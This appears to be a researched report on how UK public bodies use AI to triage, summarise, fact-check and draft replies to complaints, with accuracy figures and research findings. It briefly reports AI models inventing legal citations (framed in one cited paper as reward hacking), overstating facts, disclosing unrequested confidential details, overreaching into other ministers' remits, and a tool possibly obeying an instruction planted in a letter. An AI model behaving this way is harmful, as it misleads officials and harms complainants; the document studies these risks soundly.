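What happens to those two depends on who reads the messages sorted as routine, and when. If staff read them the same day, the mistake causes a delay of a few hours. If staff work to the time limits in the councils' code, a missed complaint could wait a week for an acknowledgement and another two weeks for a reply. If software answers routine messages by itself, perhaps nobody will ever read them.

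Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this risk. The tool in the example makes 51 mistakes in 1,000 messages, so it is about 95% accurate. A tool that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate but would miss all 20 urgent messages. A public body should therefore ask what share of urgent messages the tool finds (its recall) and what share of its flags are correct (its precision).

Lowering the threshold for a flag catches more of the urgent cases but also flags more messages wrongly. If the tool then found 19 of the 20 urgent cases but wrongly flagged 15% of the other messages, staff would have 166 messages to read first instead of 67. Reading 99 more messages to find one more urgent case may well be worthwhile if that case involves a child at risk.

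Missed cases are also hard to find afterwards. If a manager in the original example read 100 of the 933 unflagged messages at random, there would be about an 80% chance of finding neither of the two missed cases. Finding none in a sample of that size would be only weak evidence that the tool was safe.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) publishes recall and precision figures for a tool it uses on messages from people who claim Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. According to DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, the tool checks about 2 million messages a month for signs that someone may be at risk of harm. In 2024 its recall was 79.7% and its precision was 15.3%. If 1% of messages were urgent, roughly the proportion in the data DWP used to build the tool, it would miss about 4,000 urgent messages a month and wrongly flag about 88,000 others.

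The true recall may be lower. DWP built and tested the tool on messages that specialist staff had flagged, but those staff had flagged only messages containing particular keywords. An urgent message that used other words could therefore count as non-urgent in the test, and missing it would not reduce the tool's measured recall.

DWP limits the harm by using the tool only to set the order of work. Case managers still read every message and can add or remove flags. Under the previous system, flagging by hand took more than 24 hours, so even an imperfect tool can get help to some people sooner. PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) linked the tool to a promise by the department's most senior official to use technology to support vulnerable claimants. The tool searches for words and phrases, gives each a weight and flags the message if the result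 passes a threshold. DWP considered language models but was not using them for this task when it published the record in October 2025.

### Sorting tools in UK public bodies

DWP's figures come from the government's public register of algorithmic tools. Central government departments have to publish records of tools within the register's scope, while other public bodies are only encouraged to, according to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*. In June 2026, the register's list of organisations, *Algorithmic transparency records*, included only nine of the UK's several hundred councils. The register therefore shows much more about departments than about the councils in the November coverage.

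| Tool | Status | Scale | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DWP, Universal Credit messages | In use | About 2 million messages a month | Recall 79.7%, precision 15.3% |
| DWP, letters | In use | About 25,000 documents a day | None |
| Foreign Office, emails | In use since March 2024 | About 30,540 emails a month | About 60% for the main category |
| Treasury, emails | In use | Not given | About 70% |
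| ICO, case creation | In use | Expected to create about 5,700 of 6,340 cases a month | None on its own cases |
| Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, website chatbot | Launched January 2026 | 1,000 to 2,000 interactions a month | None |
| PHSO, scoring of complaints | Planned for 2026-27 | Not given | None |

DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* comes closest to ordinary complaint triage. It covers post that does not arrive on one of the department's own forms. BART, a language model released by Facebook's AI researchers, compares each letter with statements such as "this letter is about a change of address" and estimates how likely each one is to be true. The tool first looks for eight kinds of vulnerability, including domestic abuse and risk of suicide, and staff check a daily list of the people it has identified. It gives letters with no sign of vulnerability one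 of nine topic labels.

DWP tested this tool on at least 15 invented documents per theme, some public examples and two real letters with the personal details removed. DWP reports "stable performance" but gives no figures. Staff then checked the results every day in a controlled trial and adjusted the thresholds. These checks are better evidence than the first tests, but DWP has not published what staff found.

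In the Foreign Office's *Correspondence Triage*, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, chose the right main category for about 60% of emails, up from 34% with an older model. If that held for all 30,540 emails a month, about 12,200 would start in the wrong category. The department also reports 73% accuracy for an earlier category classifier, but doesn't explain why this is so much higher than 34%. One possible reason is that the developers trained that classifier on emails cut down to the part that showed the category, while real emails arrive whole.

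The same tool also labels emails by whether they need a response. It was right 90% of the time in testing, but a mistake about this could matter more than a wrong topic label because the sender might get no reply. The FCDO says staff review all emails after triage and can overwrite the labels. Staff also prepare and sign off the replies.

Newswav's *Treasury using AI to reply to taxpayers’ emails* reported that the Treasury's system also summarises emails and adds flags such as "high risk", with about 70% accuracy in tests. Despite the headline, officials still write the replies, although the software may suggest standard lines.

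These results come from models that are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer ones would probably sort complaints more accurately, but general benchmarks can't show by how much. The ICO lists GPT-4.1's scores on tests of general knowledge and advanced mathematics, which are a poor guide to how often it links a complaint to the wrong organisation.

The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman (LGSCO in the register) launched an AI chatbot on 12 January 2026, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Ombudsman launches new AI assistant for complainants*. The chatbot answers questions before people complain, using the ombudsman's own website and documents. The ombudsman hopes this will reduce the number of complaints made too early or to the wrong body. The chatbot makes no decisions, and people can complain whatever it tells them. The next day, the Housing Ombudsman stopped accepting new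 enquiries by email and directed people to an online form.

The PHSO's plans go further, because its triage decides which complaints get an investigation. The PHSO scores each case out of ten for the severity of the injustice, barriers to justice, wider public interest and signs of a systemic problem. When scoring began in April 2025, it investigated cases that scored three or more. In November it raised the minimum to four, its chief executive, Rebecca Hilsenrath, told the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee. Her example of a three was a patient left in moderate pain by delayed surgery.

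PHSO's *Business plan 2026 to 2027* includes making this scoring "automated and assisted by AI". At the current threshold, an error of one point could decide whether anyone investigates the complaint. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) ethics and transparency policy* (2026) rules out AI decisions on complaints that have passed triage, but allows automated decisions during triage, with staff reviews as a safeguard.

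There is much less evidence from councils. Wiltshire Council uses AI for complaints administration, which may or may not include sorting, and has published no accuracy figure. About 40 schools use an AI-assisted platform to log, categorise and manage complaints, according to the solicitors in Local Government Lawyer, who cite the newspaper Schools Week.

### Long and mixed complaints

Long letters make it easier to miss an urgent problem. For example, a daughter might send twenty pages about the bills for her mother's home care and mention on page 14 that a carer has twice left her mother without food. A tool that picks the main topic would correctly choose billing and send the letter to the finance team. The solicitors in Local Government Lawyer warn that AI may fail to identify safeguarding issues, meaning signs that a child or vulnerable adult is at risk of abuse or neglect.

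Some models can't process a long letter all at once. The standard version of BART accepts about 750 words, so software has to cut or divide anything longer. DWP does not explain how its system handles longer letters. GPT-4.1 can accept hundreds of pages, but it may still miss one sentence among them.

A safer design checks each page for risk as a separate step, whatever the letter's main topic. Inspectors already have a tool that checks free-text survey answers for safeguarding concerns, according to the government's register, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*. But checking every page increases false alarms. If the tool wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 2% of harmless two-page letters and 18% of harmless twenty-page ones. If letters got longer, the urgent queue would therefore grow even if no more people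 were in danger.

Safety filters can cause a different error. If Microsoft's filter blocks an email to the Foreign Office as offensive or too sensitive, the FCDO tool classes it as offensive, and staff can then review it. A detailed account of sexual abuse could set off such a filter. A body that copied this design without the review might set aside the emails that most needed an answer.

The sender's style can also affect how urgent a complaint looks. A chatbot asked for a strong letter may add phrases such as "immediate risk" to a routine grievance. Hilsenrath told the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee that the PHSO at first gave the public little detail about its scoring, partly because it knew complainants were using AI. The PHSO later decided to explain the system and suggest questions that people could put to a chatbot. Complaints written without help can look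 less urgent than they are, since DWP acknowledges that unusual spelling can mislead its tool. *AI in LA triage services*, a University of Warwick briefing, identifies disabled people and people facing language or digital barriers as groups that automated triage in councils could disadvantage.

A message that raises several matters needs several labels. If a driver's letter combines a parking dispute, a complaint about the warden and an FOI request, a tool that allows one label per message will start only one of the three processes. HM Revenue and Customs avoids this when sorting customer feedback, because its *Organisational listening tool* checks each comment against each theme separately and can give it several labels. Even with several labels allowed, a tool that recognised each of the driver's three matters 90% of the time, independently of the others, would find all three in only 73%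 of such letters.

Sorting tools can also misclassify a complaint as an enquiry, particularly when the writer is polite. "Could you tell me why nobody has come about the damp since March?" is a question, but the tenant is plainly dissatisfied. If software files it as an enquiry, the tenant may get a standard reply about how to report damp. The complaint deadlines do not start, and the tenant may never hear about the second stage of the complaints process or the ombudsman.

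Small error rates in sorting could make a large difference to complaint figures. If 5% of Wiltshire's 2,384 service requests in 2025-26 had really been complaints, the council would have missed about 119, equal to 15% of the 783 complaints it recorded. These errors would also make the council's figures look better, so managers would have little reason to look for them.

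## Summarising long complaints and checking their claims

A case officer who receives a twenty-page complaint has to extract the grievance and the remedy the person wants, then check the facts, laws and court cases the letter relies on. According to an article by solicitors in Local Government Lawyer, public bodies have a legal duty to do both, since they must verify a complaint as well as consider and answer it. Both jobs are harder when a letter sounds expert but is wrong. *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints*, a briefing on schools by the law firm CMS, says many complaints make confident legal claims based on a misunderstanding of the law.

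### A complaint about a parking fine

Here is an invented example. A driver sends a council several pages about a £50 parking fine. Beneath the legal language, the letter makes six claims:

1. On 3 September, the payment machine by the lift in a council car park was not working.
2. The only other machine was up a flight of stairs, and the driver could not leave their father, who has dementia, on his own.
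3. The driver rang the number on the machine at 2.05pm and received a fault reference. A warden issued the fine at 2.20pm.
4. The driver challenged the fine on 5 September and has heard nothing for seven weeks.
5. In *Tallis v Westbridge Council* (2019), a court ruled that a faulty machine cancels every fine issued in the same car park.
6. The Equality Act 2010 bans councils from fining anyone who is looking after a disabled passenger.

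The driver wants the council to cancel the fine and apologise for not replying. Failing that, the driver asks to pay the lower early-payment rate, which expired while the driver was waiting for a reply.

A language model might produce this summary: "The resident disputes a £50 parking fine issued on 3 September because the payment machines were not working. Under *Tallis v Westbridge Council* (2019) and the Equality Act 2010, the fine is invalid. The resident wants it cancelled and an apology."

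The summary is clear, and nothing in it looks odd. It still drops or changes most of what the officer needs.

| Point in the letter | What the summary does | How the officer would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| One machine was broken | Changes it to "machines" | Compare the letter with the fault log |
| The father and the stairs | Drops them | Read the letter |
| The fault reference | Drops it | Read the letter, or find the call in the fault log |
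| Seven weeks without a reply | Drops it | Read the letter, or look up the fine in the parking records |
| The request for the lower rate | Drops it | Read the letter |
| The *Tallis* ruling | Presents it as law | Search for the judgment |
| The Equality Act | Presents the driver's reading as law | Read the Act, which requires reasonable adjustments for disabled people but contains no such ban |

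Leaving out the council's seven weeks of silence could do the most harm, because that delay is a matter for the complaints procedure, not the penalty process. An officer who saw only the summary might pass everything to the parking team, and nobody would investigate the delay. Changing one machine to "machines" could make the driver look dishonest, because the log would show that the second machine worked all afternoon.

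The officer could find both legal errors without opening the letter, since the summary names the case and the Act, but nothing in the summary shows that points were dropped. The surest way to catch dropped points is to list the letter's claims, dates and requests first and then look for each one in the summary, but that uses up the reading time the summary was supposed to save. A faster method is to have the model produce the list, with the sender's exact words and a page number for each entry. The officer can then check the entries quickly and skim the rest of the letter for anything missing.

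### What summaries leave out

Research on long legal documents supports asking for a list. In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) had 12 language models summarise 100 American lawsuits, most filed in 2025. They compared the results with legal experts' summaries, using a checklist of 26 items such as the filing date and the remedies sought. Even with the checklist in its instructions, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, captured only 55.3% of the checklist information in the experts' summaries (its recall). Its precision was higher, at 66.6%. Precision exceeded recall by at least ten points for 10 of the 12 models, so omissions were a bigger problem than errors.

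Complaints should be easier to summarise than these lawsuits, which ranged from about 50 pages to nearly 800 (at 500 words to a page), spread over many documents. But length doesn't fully explain the failure, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's combined score for precision and recall fell by only about 10% between the shortest cases and the longest.

Changing the task made more difference. When models worked through the documents in sections and filled in the checklist as they went, recall was 28 points higher on average than in the top models' summaries. A council could write a similar checklist for complaints, covering what happened, who was affected, what evidence the person has, what they have already tried and what they want. It would also need space for anything else, since 78% of the experts' summaries contained facts that fitted none of the original 26 items.

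A summary with no hallucinations can still be incomplete. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no false statements in 75 answers about cancer research papers. But both models left out points that experts had included, and Gemini 2.5 Pro left out more than the smaller models did.

How many omissions matter depends partly on who is judging. For *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions that a tool had found in 25 AI-written hospital summaries. They agreed that 71 were clinically meaningful, and at least one of them considered 141 to be. Of the 25 summaries, 24 had at least one omission that both considered meaningful. Two case officers would probably also disagree about whether the driver's request for the lower rate belonged in the summary.

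The change from "machine" to "machines" is an overstatement, a type of error that researchers have measured in summaries of medical research. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* compared AI summaries with human-written ones from a medical journal's digest. This 2025 study found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries, and that newer models such as ChatGPT-4o overgeneralised more than older ones. In a complaint, the same error could turn "the carer missed two visits in March" into "the carer regularly misses visits", which the council could disprove even though the original complaint was true.

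Summaries of many letters at once may also under-represent minority views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that models tend to do this when they summarise large numbers of public comments. In an example from *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026), a summary by Haiku, a small Anthropic model, kept three arguments for a proposal but reduced the whole opposition to one, while Anthropic's larger Sonnet model kept considerably more. In a summary of 50 complaints about a car park, 47 of them about fines, the three about disabled access might disappear.

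### Using a second model to find omissions

A public body could have a second model check the first model's summaries instead of rereading the letters, but this works much better for false statements than for omissions. The checker compares each statement in the summary with the original letter, so it has nothing to look up when a point is missing.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured the difference using notes of medical consultations. They removed one fact from some notes and added or altered one in others, then tested whether eight designs of AI checker would score each flawed note below the correct version. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance, the checkers scored 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones. Rewording the instructions and taking votes among several answers did not make the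 checkers usable.

The model detected omissions better when it first listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the more sensitive of two such methods flagged only 36.9% of the notes with an omission, and it also flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. Fox and colleagues also cite an experiment in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so people who read the original may not share the model's difficulty with omissions.

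*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) instead changed the original and left the summary alone. In the parking example, a tool would replace "seven weeks" in the letter with "two weeks" and measure whether the model then assigned the summary a lower probability. The probability should fall if the summary mentioned the delay, but change little if the summary had left it out.

On 80 pairs of complete and incomplete summaries, this method scored up to 0.825, compared with 0.640 for the best checker that only read the text. Chance was again 0.5. But rephrasing a fact also changed the likelihoods, and when Karkehabadi and colleagues allowed for this in a simpler version of the test, its scores fell to about 0.6. Someone also has to choose which fact to test, so the method could help confirm that a summary includes a known deadline but would not find a problem that nobody had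 thought to look for.

### Different summaries of the same facts

Omissions are also unfair if they affect some people more than others. The closest evidence to English council work is a London School of Economics study, *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025). The study used descriptions of older people's needs that social workers in a London borough had written between 2010 and 2020. A language model made a copy of each description with only the gender reversed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Rickman removed pairs that no longer matched or made sense, which left 617 pairs. Four models then summarised both versions of each at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries.

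Meta's Llama 3 treated men and women alike on the study's measures. Google's Gemma did not, as these counts of words in its summaries show:

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |

In one pair, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". Rickman tested whether the models had invented conditions for the men and found only 18 invented medical terms in about 1.6 million checks. The difference came mainly from the models leaving out or softening details about the women.

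The overall gap in physical health terms is about 5%, too small for an officer to notice in a single summary. It could matter over thousands of cases because councils allocate care according to need, but Rickman did not test whether the summaries changed anyone's care. The texts were short (200 to 500 words), and Gemma and Llama 3 were small models from 2024. The result is stronger evidence of differences between models than of bias against women in today's models.

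A council could run the same test on the model it plans to use. Staff would take old complaints, change only the name and pronouns, and compare the model's summaries of the two versions. Adult social care complaints would be a sensible place to start because they contain the same kind of detail as Rickman's records.

### Whether models favour AI-written letters

A model that reads complaints could also be influenced by how they are written. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked five models to choose between products, research papers and films presented in pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair described the same item, but a person had written one and a language model the other. When GPT-4 had written the AI version, the models chose it 89% of the time for products, 78% for papers and 70% for films. People chose it 36% of the time for products, 61% for papers and 58% for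 films.

The human figures come from only 13 research assistants, so the size of the gap is uncertain. There was almost no gap for films when the older GPT-3.5 wrote the text. The order of the two texts also affected the models' choices, so Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of these choices to see whether each model favoured its own writing. The estimated advantage was 1.9 percentage points, which was within the margin of error. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. If the same were true of complaints, a council could not avoid the effect by choosing a different model from the one its residents use. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares this interest.

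These results are hard to apply to complaints. The models in the experiment chose between two descriptions of the same thing, whereas a summarising tool works from one letter. The human-written texts were also probably better than most complaints. *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) points out that experts typically write product descriptions and abstracts. Many residents have little practice at formal writing, so a chatbot's version of their complaint may be clearer, and a human officer might prefer it too. The models tested also all date from 2024 or earlier.

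A preference for AI-written text would matter most where a tool scores or ranks complaints, as the PHSO plans. A public body could test for it by writing the same grievance twice, once in a resident's own words and once with a chatbot, and comparing the scores. If they differ, converting each letter into a plain list of facts before scoring it might help. Żatuchin cites an experiment in which putting competing answers into one style reduced models' preference for their own answers by a third to a half.

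Telling the model which letters are AI-assisted could create the opposite bias. Researchers at Princeton University (2025) gave people and models pairs of texts and sometimes swapped the authorship labels. People and models both favoured text labelled as human-written, and the models' bias was 2.5 times as strong. Text from outside the organisation can also mislead a tool, for example if the tool treats a sentence in a letter as an instruction.

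### Checking laws and court cases

A chatbot can produce a fake case name like *Tallis v Westbridge Council* in seconds because it only has to generate plausible words. An officer can confirm a real case with one successful search, but a failed search does not prove the case is invented. The sender may have misspelt the name or given the wrong year, or the database may not include the judgment. Free UK collections such as the National Archives' Find Case Law service hold many rulings by the higher courts, but most county court judgments never appear in them. The officer may have to search several collections under several spellings and still be unsure.

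*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) checked 40,840 citations produced by language models and found that 21.7% were real, 42.9% were fabricated and 35.4% were unverifiable. The unverifiable group included any legal citation with no match in a large free database of American judgments, because a real but obscure case might be missing from it. An officer who cannot find *Tallis* should likewise record that the search failed, not that the case does not exist.

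Officers still need to check citations written by newer chatbots. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 requests for American legal documents. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from around 25% with early models to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, than the earliest models. If each citation in a letter had a 6.57% chance of being false, a letter with ten citations would have about an even chance of containing at least one false one, and the officer would have to check all ten to find out.

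Professionals miss false citations too. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one High Court dispute, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that AI had made up.

Checking tools are good at noticing when the wrong case is cited, but much worse at noticing when a real case does not support the argument. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) altered correct citations from American legal documents, then gave 14 model set-ups the passage and the text of the cited source. The models caught 93% to 100% of the errors when the altered citation pointed to an unrelated case. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in lawyers' written arguments. They tended to accept a page because it discussed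 the right subject, even if it did not support the claim.

As with sorting tools, catching more errors means more false alarms. Verma found that GPT-4o caught more wrong pages in court opinions than the other models did, but it also flagged about a third of the correct citations. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 4% of correct citations but missed nearly two thirds of the wrong pages.

Liu and colleagues tested a tool in which GPT-5 searched legal databases itself. It found 84.4% of the false citations, but its combined score for precision and recall was only 55%, which implies that about six in ten of its warnings were wrong. It took an average of 15.3 steps to check each short extract, and it could not check material missing from those databases. Paid services also make errors. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) cites an earlier study in which leading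 legal research products gave false information more than 17% of the time.

Both tests of checking tools used American cases, and Verma left out statutes. That gap is significant for UK public bodies, which have told the ICO that AI-written requests often misquote legislation, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Information Commissioner publishes guidance for public bodies*. In the parking complaint, a lookup would confirm that the Equality Act 2010 exists, but the officer would still have to read the relevant part to learn that the driver had misunderstood it.

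Officers can avoid some of this work by first asking whether a legal claim could change the outcome. If the fault log shows that the machine by the lift was broken and that the driver had reported it, the council may cancel the fine without checking whether *Tallis* exists.

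## Drafting the reply

Once a case officer has checked the facts, the resident needs a letter explaining what the council found and what it will do about it. A language model can write such a letter in under a minute even if nobody has investigated the complaint, and the letter can include a plausible but made-up account of the investigation.

### What a good reply contains

Under the code for English councils, councils should reply to every point in a complaint and give reasons. A stage 1 reply should also explain how to ask for stage 2. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman wants councils to be able to put things right at either stage, so that nobody has to escalate a complaint to get a remedy.

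The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman gives government departments more detailed advice in *Writing and communicating your final response* and its *Step-by-step guide*. The letter should open with the issues and the outcome the complainant wanted, then explain how the organisation investigated. It should present the evidence, including the complainant's account and anything that counts against the organisation. It should then set out what happened and what should have happened under the relevant law or policy. The difference between the two is the finding. If something went wrong, the letter should describe the effect on the complainant, apologise and offer a remedy, such as a new decision or compensation. It should end with the next stage of appeal.

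For complaints about the NHS and adult social care in England, the law requires some of this. The regulation headed *Investigation and response* requires a written response, signed by the responsible person, that explains how the body considered the complaint, what it concluded and whether it has taken, or plans to take, any action needed.

The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman says an apology should express regret, accept responsibility and explain why it is needed, and warns against phrases such as "I'm sorry you feel like that." In the parking example, the council might write: "You challenged the fine on 5 September and we did not answer for seven weeks. We are sorry. Our delay meant you missed the chance to pay the lower rate, so we will accept that rate now."

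People also write poor apologies without AI. The Housing Ombudsman orders more than 4,000 apologies a year, according to Property118's *Ombudsman calls for stronger apologies from social housing landlords* (2026). In one case, Bristol City Council apologised for "inconvenience" to a resident who felt unable to stay at home because of anti-social behaviour. In another, Southern Housing failed to replace windows for three and a half years, and apologised only for leading the resident to believe it would replace them. A fair test of an AI draft would compare it with letters like these as well as with an ideal apology.

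The ombudsman for departments also advises staff to use the complainant's own words where they can, to show that they have listened. This is harder with an AI-assisted complaint, because a phrase such as "profound and ongoing distress" may be the chatbot's, and a reply that repeats it could sound strange to the complainant. A short telephone call would let the officer hear the complainant's own words.

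### What information a drafting tool has

A general assistant such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT drafts from what the officer gives it and from its training. If the officer pastes in the driver's letter and asks for a reply, the assistant will write a complete letter even though it has only the driver's version of events. Some workplace versions can also search the officer's emails and files, but this helps only if the fault log is among them.

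A retrieval tool searches a collection of approved documents and writes from what it finds. The Department for Education's *Correspondence Drafter* works like this:

1. Software converts the department's briefing packs into lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the text, and stores them.
2. A member of staff pastes an incoming email into the tool.
3. The software finds the passages closest in meaning to the email.
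4. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, uses those passages to write a reply.
5. The member of staff edits the draft, copies it into a new email and checks it again before sending it.

If the question falls outside the briefing packs, the tool should reply that the information is not available. This makes invented policy less likely, but a reply could still be based on old policy. The packs the department lists for developing and testing the tool include one from October 2022 and one from August 2023. The packs also contain no case records, so the tool could explain the rules on school admissions but not why a particular school turned a child away.

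The Crown Prosecution Service's *Correspondence Drafting Tool* puts details from the CPS case management system into standard letters and emails. Fixed rules usually choose the template, and an AI model chooses when the rules cannot. The model also turns legal language into plain English. It appears to write little of each letter. According to published usage figures, it produced about 19,850 tokens (word fragments) in 230 requests, or roughly 65 words per request. Some requests may only have selected a template, so the passages it writes could be longer.

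A template suits the parts of a reply that never change, such as the ombudsman's contact details, because the model does not write them and so cannot get them wrong. A council could also use a template to insert the date of the driver's challenge and the number of days it had gone unanswered. But if staff had logged the challenge three weeks late, the letter would state the wrong delay.

None of these tools can establish whether the driver could safely have left their father at the bottom of the stairs. Someone has to ask the driver and decide whether to accept the answer. If Wiltshire goes ahead with AI first drafts, the records its tool can access will probably matter more than how well the tool writes.

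### Drafting tools in UK public bodies

Few of the UK tools with published details draft replies to complaints. Most answer general enquiries, which are easier because the same answer suits many people.

| Organisation | What the AI does | Status | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department for Education | Drafts replies to enquiries from briefing packs | Private beta | 30 minutes cut to one, by the department's own calculation |
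| Crown Prosecution Service | Fills in templates for letters and emails | Beta, 30 users in August 2025 | None |
| Treasury | Suggests replies to emails | In use | 30% higher productivity, according to the government in 2024 |
| Companies House | Helps draft replies to routine queries | In use | None for drafting alone |
| Buckinghamshire Council | Helps staff respond to complaint letters | Trial | None for complaints |
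| Carmarthenshire County Council | Answers enquiries with FAQs from its website | In use | Helped meet a ten-day complaints target, according to the council |
| About 40 schools | Help with drafting replies to complaints | In use | None |

The Department for Education's figure, thirty times as fast as drafting by hand, is the most striking, but the department calculated it before any user testing and left out the time staff spend checking. If they took five minutes over each draft, the tool would be only five times as fast. The department receives about 1,000 queries a month that need a reply and expects the finished tool to deal with 800 of them. It plans to expand the collection from four documents to about 400. *AI powered efficiency at the Department for Education*, a case study by the software supplier Made Tech, reports much faster first drafts in testing but gives no number.

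The Treasury figure comes from *UK taxman at war with the government*, in which the technology site Fudzilla summarises a report in The Telegraph. A government spokesperson gave the 30% figure after four months of use, without explaining how it was measured. The Companies House example comes from a UK government press release about a wider trial of Copilot.

Buckinghamshire is the clearest example of a council using AI for complaint replies. Staff in its specialist support office use Copilot to respond to complaint letters, and one of them told Microsoft that a person always checks and edits the output. This is good evidence that the council has used AI this way, but it is weak evidence of how well it works because Microsoft sells Copilot and published the account as a customer story. The figure for schools comes from the solicitors in Local Government Lawyer.

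Carmarthenshire's Copilot agent, described in ITPro's *How Welsh councils are improving services with Microsoft Copilot*, answers customer enquiries and does not write replies to complaints. It may have contributed to the improvement the council claims by freeing staff to work on complaints, or by answering some people before they had cause to complain. The article gives no before-and-after figures, so other changes could also explain the improvement.

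The table includes no NHS bodies or MPs' offices. The closest to an MP's office is a New Zealand ministry that tested AI on letters to ministers.

Staff seem to save some time on writing. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reported that a Department for Business and Trade trial of Copilot with 1,000 staff found the largest time savings in written tasks, but no evidence that productivity rose. Computer Weekly reported a much higher figure for email from the Alan Turing Institute, a research body, which found that AI first drafts could cut the half hour that public sector workers spend on email each day by 70%. Much of that email is routine, so the figure is a poor guide to the time saved on a letter that has to explain a finding of fault.

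### Studies of AI-drafted replies

Researchers have studied AI-drafted replies most closely in medicine, where patients write to their doctors through an online portal and software drafts an answer for the doctor to edit. Like people who complain, these patients are often worried, and the right answer depends on their records. But most of their messages are not complaints, so drafting a reply seldom involves judging the conduct of the organisation that sends it.

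The 2024 study *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* gives an early example. A patient's knee had recovered but an elbow hurt. The AI drafted a 103-word reply that mentioned a possible X-ray or physiotherapy, and the doctor sent one of 59 words. In a reply to another patient, the doctor kept the AI's first paragraph and added details about the patient to the second.

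*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies, published between 2023 and 2025, of AI-drafted replies. Reviewers often rated the drafts at least as clear and informative as doctors' own replies, and several studies found them more empathetic. In real clinics, however, doctors used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. The drafts were usually longer than doctors' own replies, and measured time savings were inconsistent, although many doctors felt their workload had eased.

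Councils should be careful with surveys of their own officers, because staff can feel that AI saves them time even when timing the work does not confirm it. The extra length of the replies also matters, because a resident who receives a ten-page answer to a twenty-page complaint may give it to a chatbot and ask for a rebuttal.

High ratings for empathy can also hide weaknesses in AI drafts. A 2025 analysis, *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality*, judged AI drafts against a standard for doctors' communication. The drafts often expressed respect but were weaker at asking useful follow-up questions, giving patients the information they needed and responding to emotion.

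| Part of the reply | General messages (139): strength | General messages: limitation | Clerical messages (62): strength | Clerical messages: limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building rapport | 51% | 19% | 26% | 13% |
| Gathering information | 30% | 37% | 2% | 13% |
| Giving information | 27% | 40% | 8% | 53% |
| Arranging next steps | 34% | 19% | 42% | 21% |
| Responding to emotion | 6% | 7% | 2% | 11% |

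The figures for emotion are based on only 26 messages. The result for clerical messages is more useful to a council because they resemble the everyday requests it receives. More than half of the draft replies to clerical messages had a problem with the information they gave. One reason may be that the model had access to patients' medications but not the notes from their appointments. A council tool with access to the parking policy but not the fault log would have a similar gap.

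Replies can also go to the wrong person or reveal too much. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes an experiment by Tse and colleagues in which GPT-4 drafted replies to messages from teenagers' accounts, including some messages written by their parents. GPT-4 identified the parent as the writer in 76% of the parents' messages. It disclosed confidential information that nobody had asked for in fewer than 1% of cases. Councils face the same problem when a daughter complains about her mother's care, since the mother may not have agreed to share everything in her file. At a rate of 1%, Wiltshire's 783 complaints in a year would lead to about eight such disclosures if nobody caught them.

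Many of these studies tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. Newer models would probably write better letters, but they would still have only the records people gave them.

### When the draft comes before the investigation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. The best recent example in government correspondence comes from a March 2026 trial at New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment. Seven people used Copilot to draft ministers' replies to letters, and staff then checked the drafts (Pennington, 2026, *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended*).

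The assessment, by the ministry and Victoria University, found large gains in efficiency. It also found hallucinations, an unsuitable tone, blanks the AI had not filled in, and "portfolio overreach", which seems to mean replies that dealt with another minister's responsibilities. An AI drafting a council's reply could make the same mistake by accepting blame for a road that another authority maintains.

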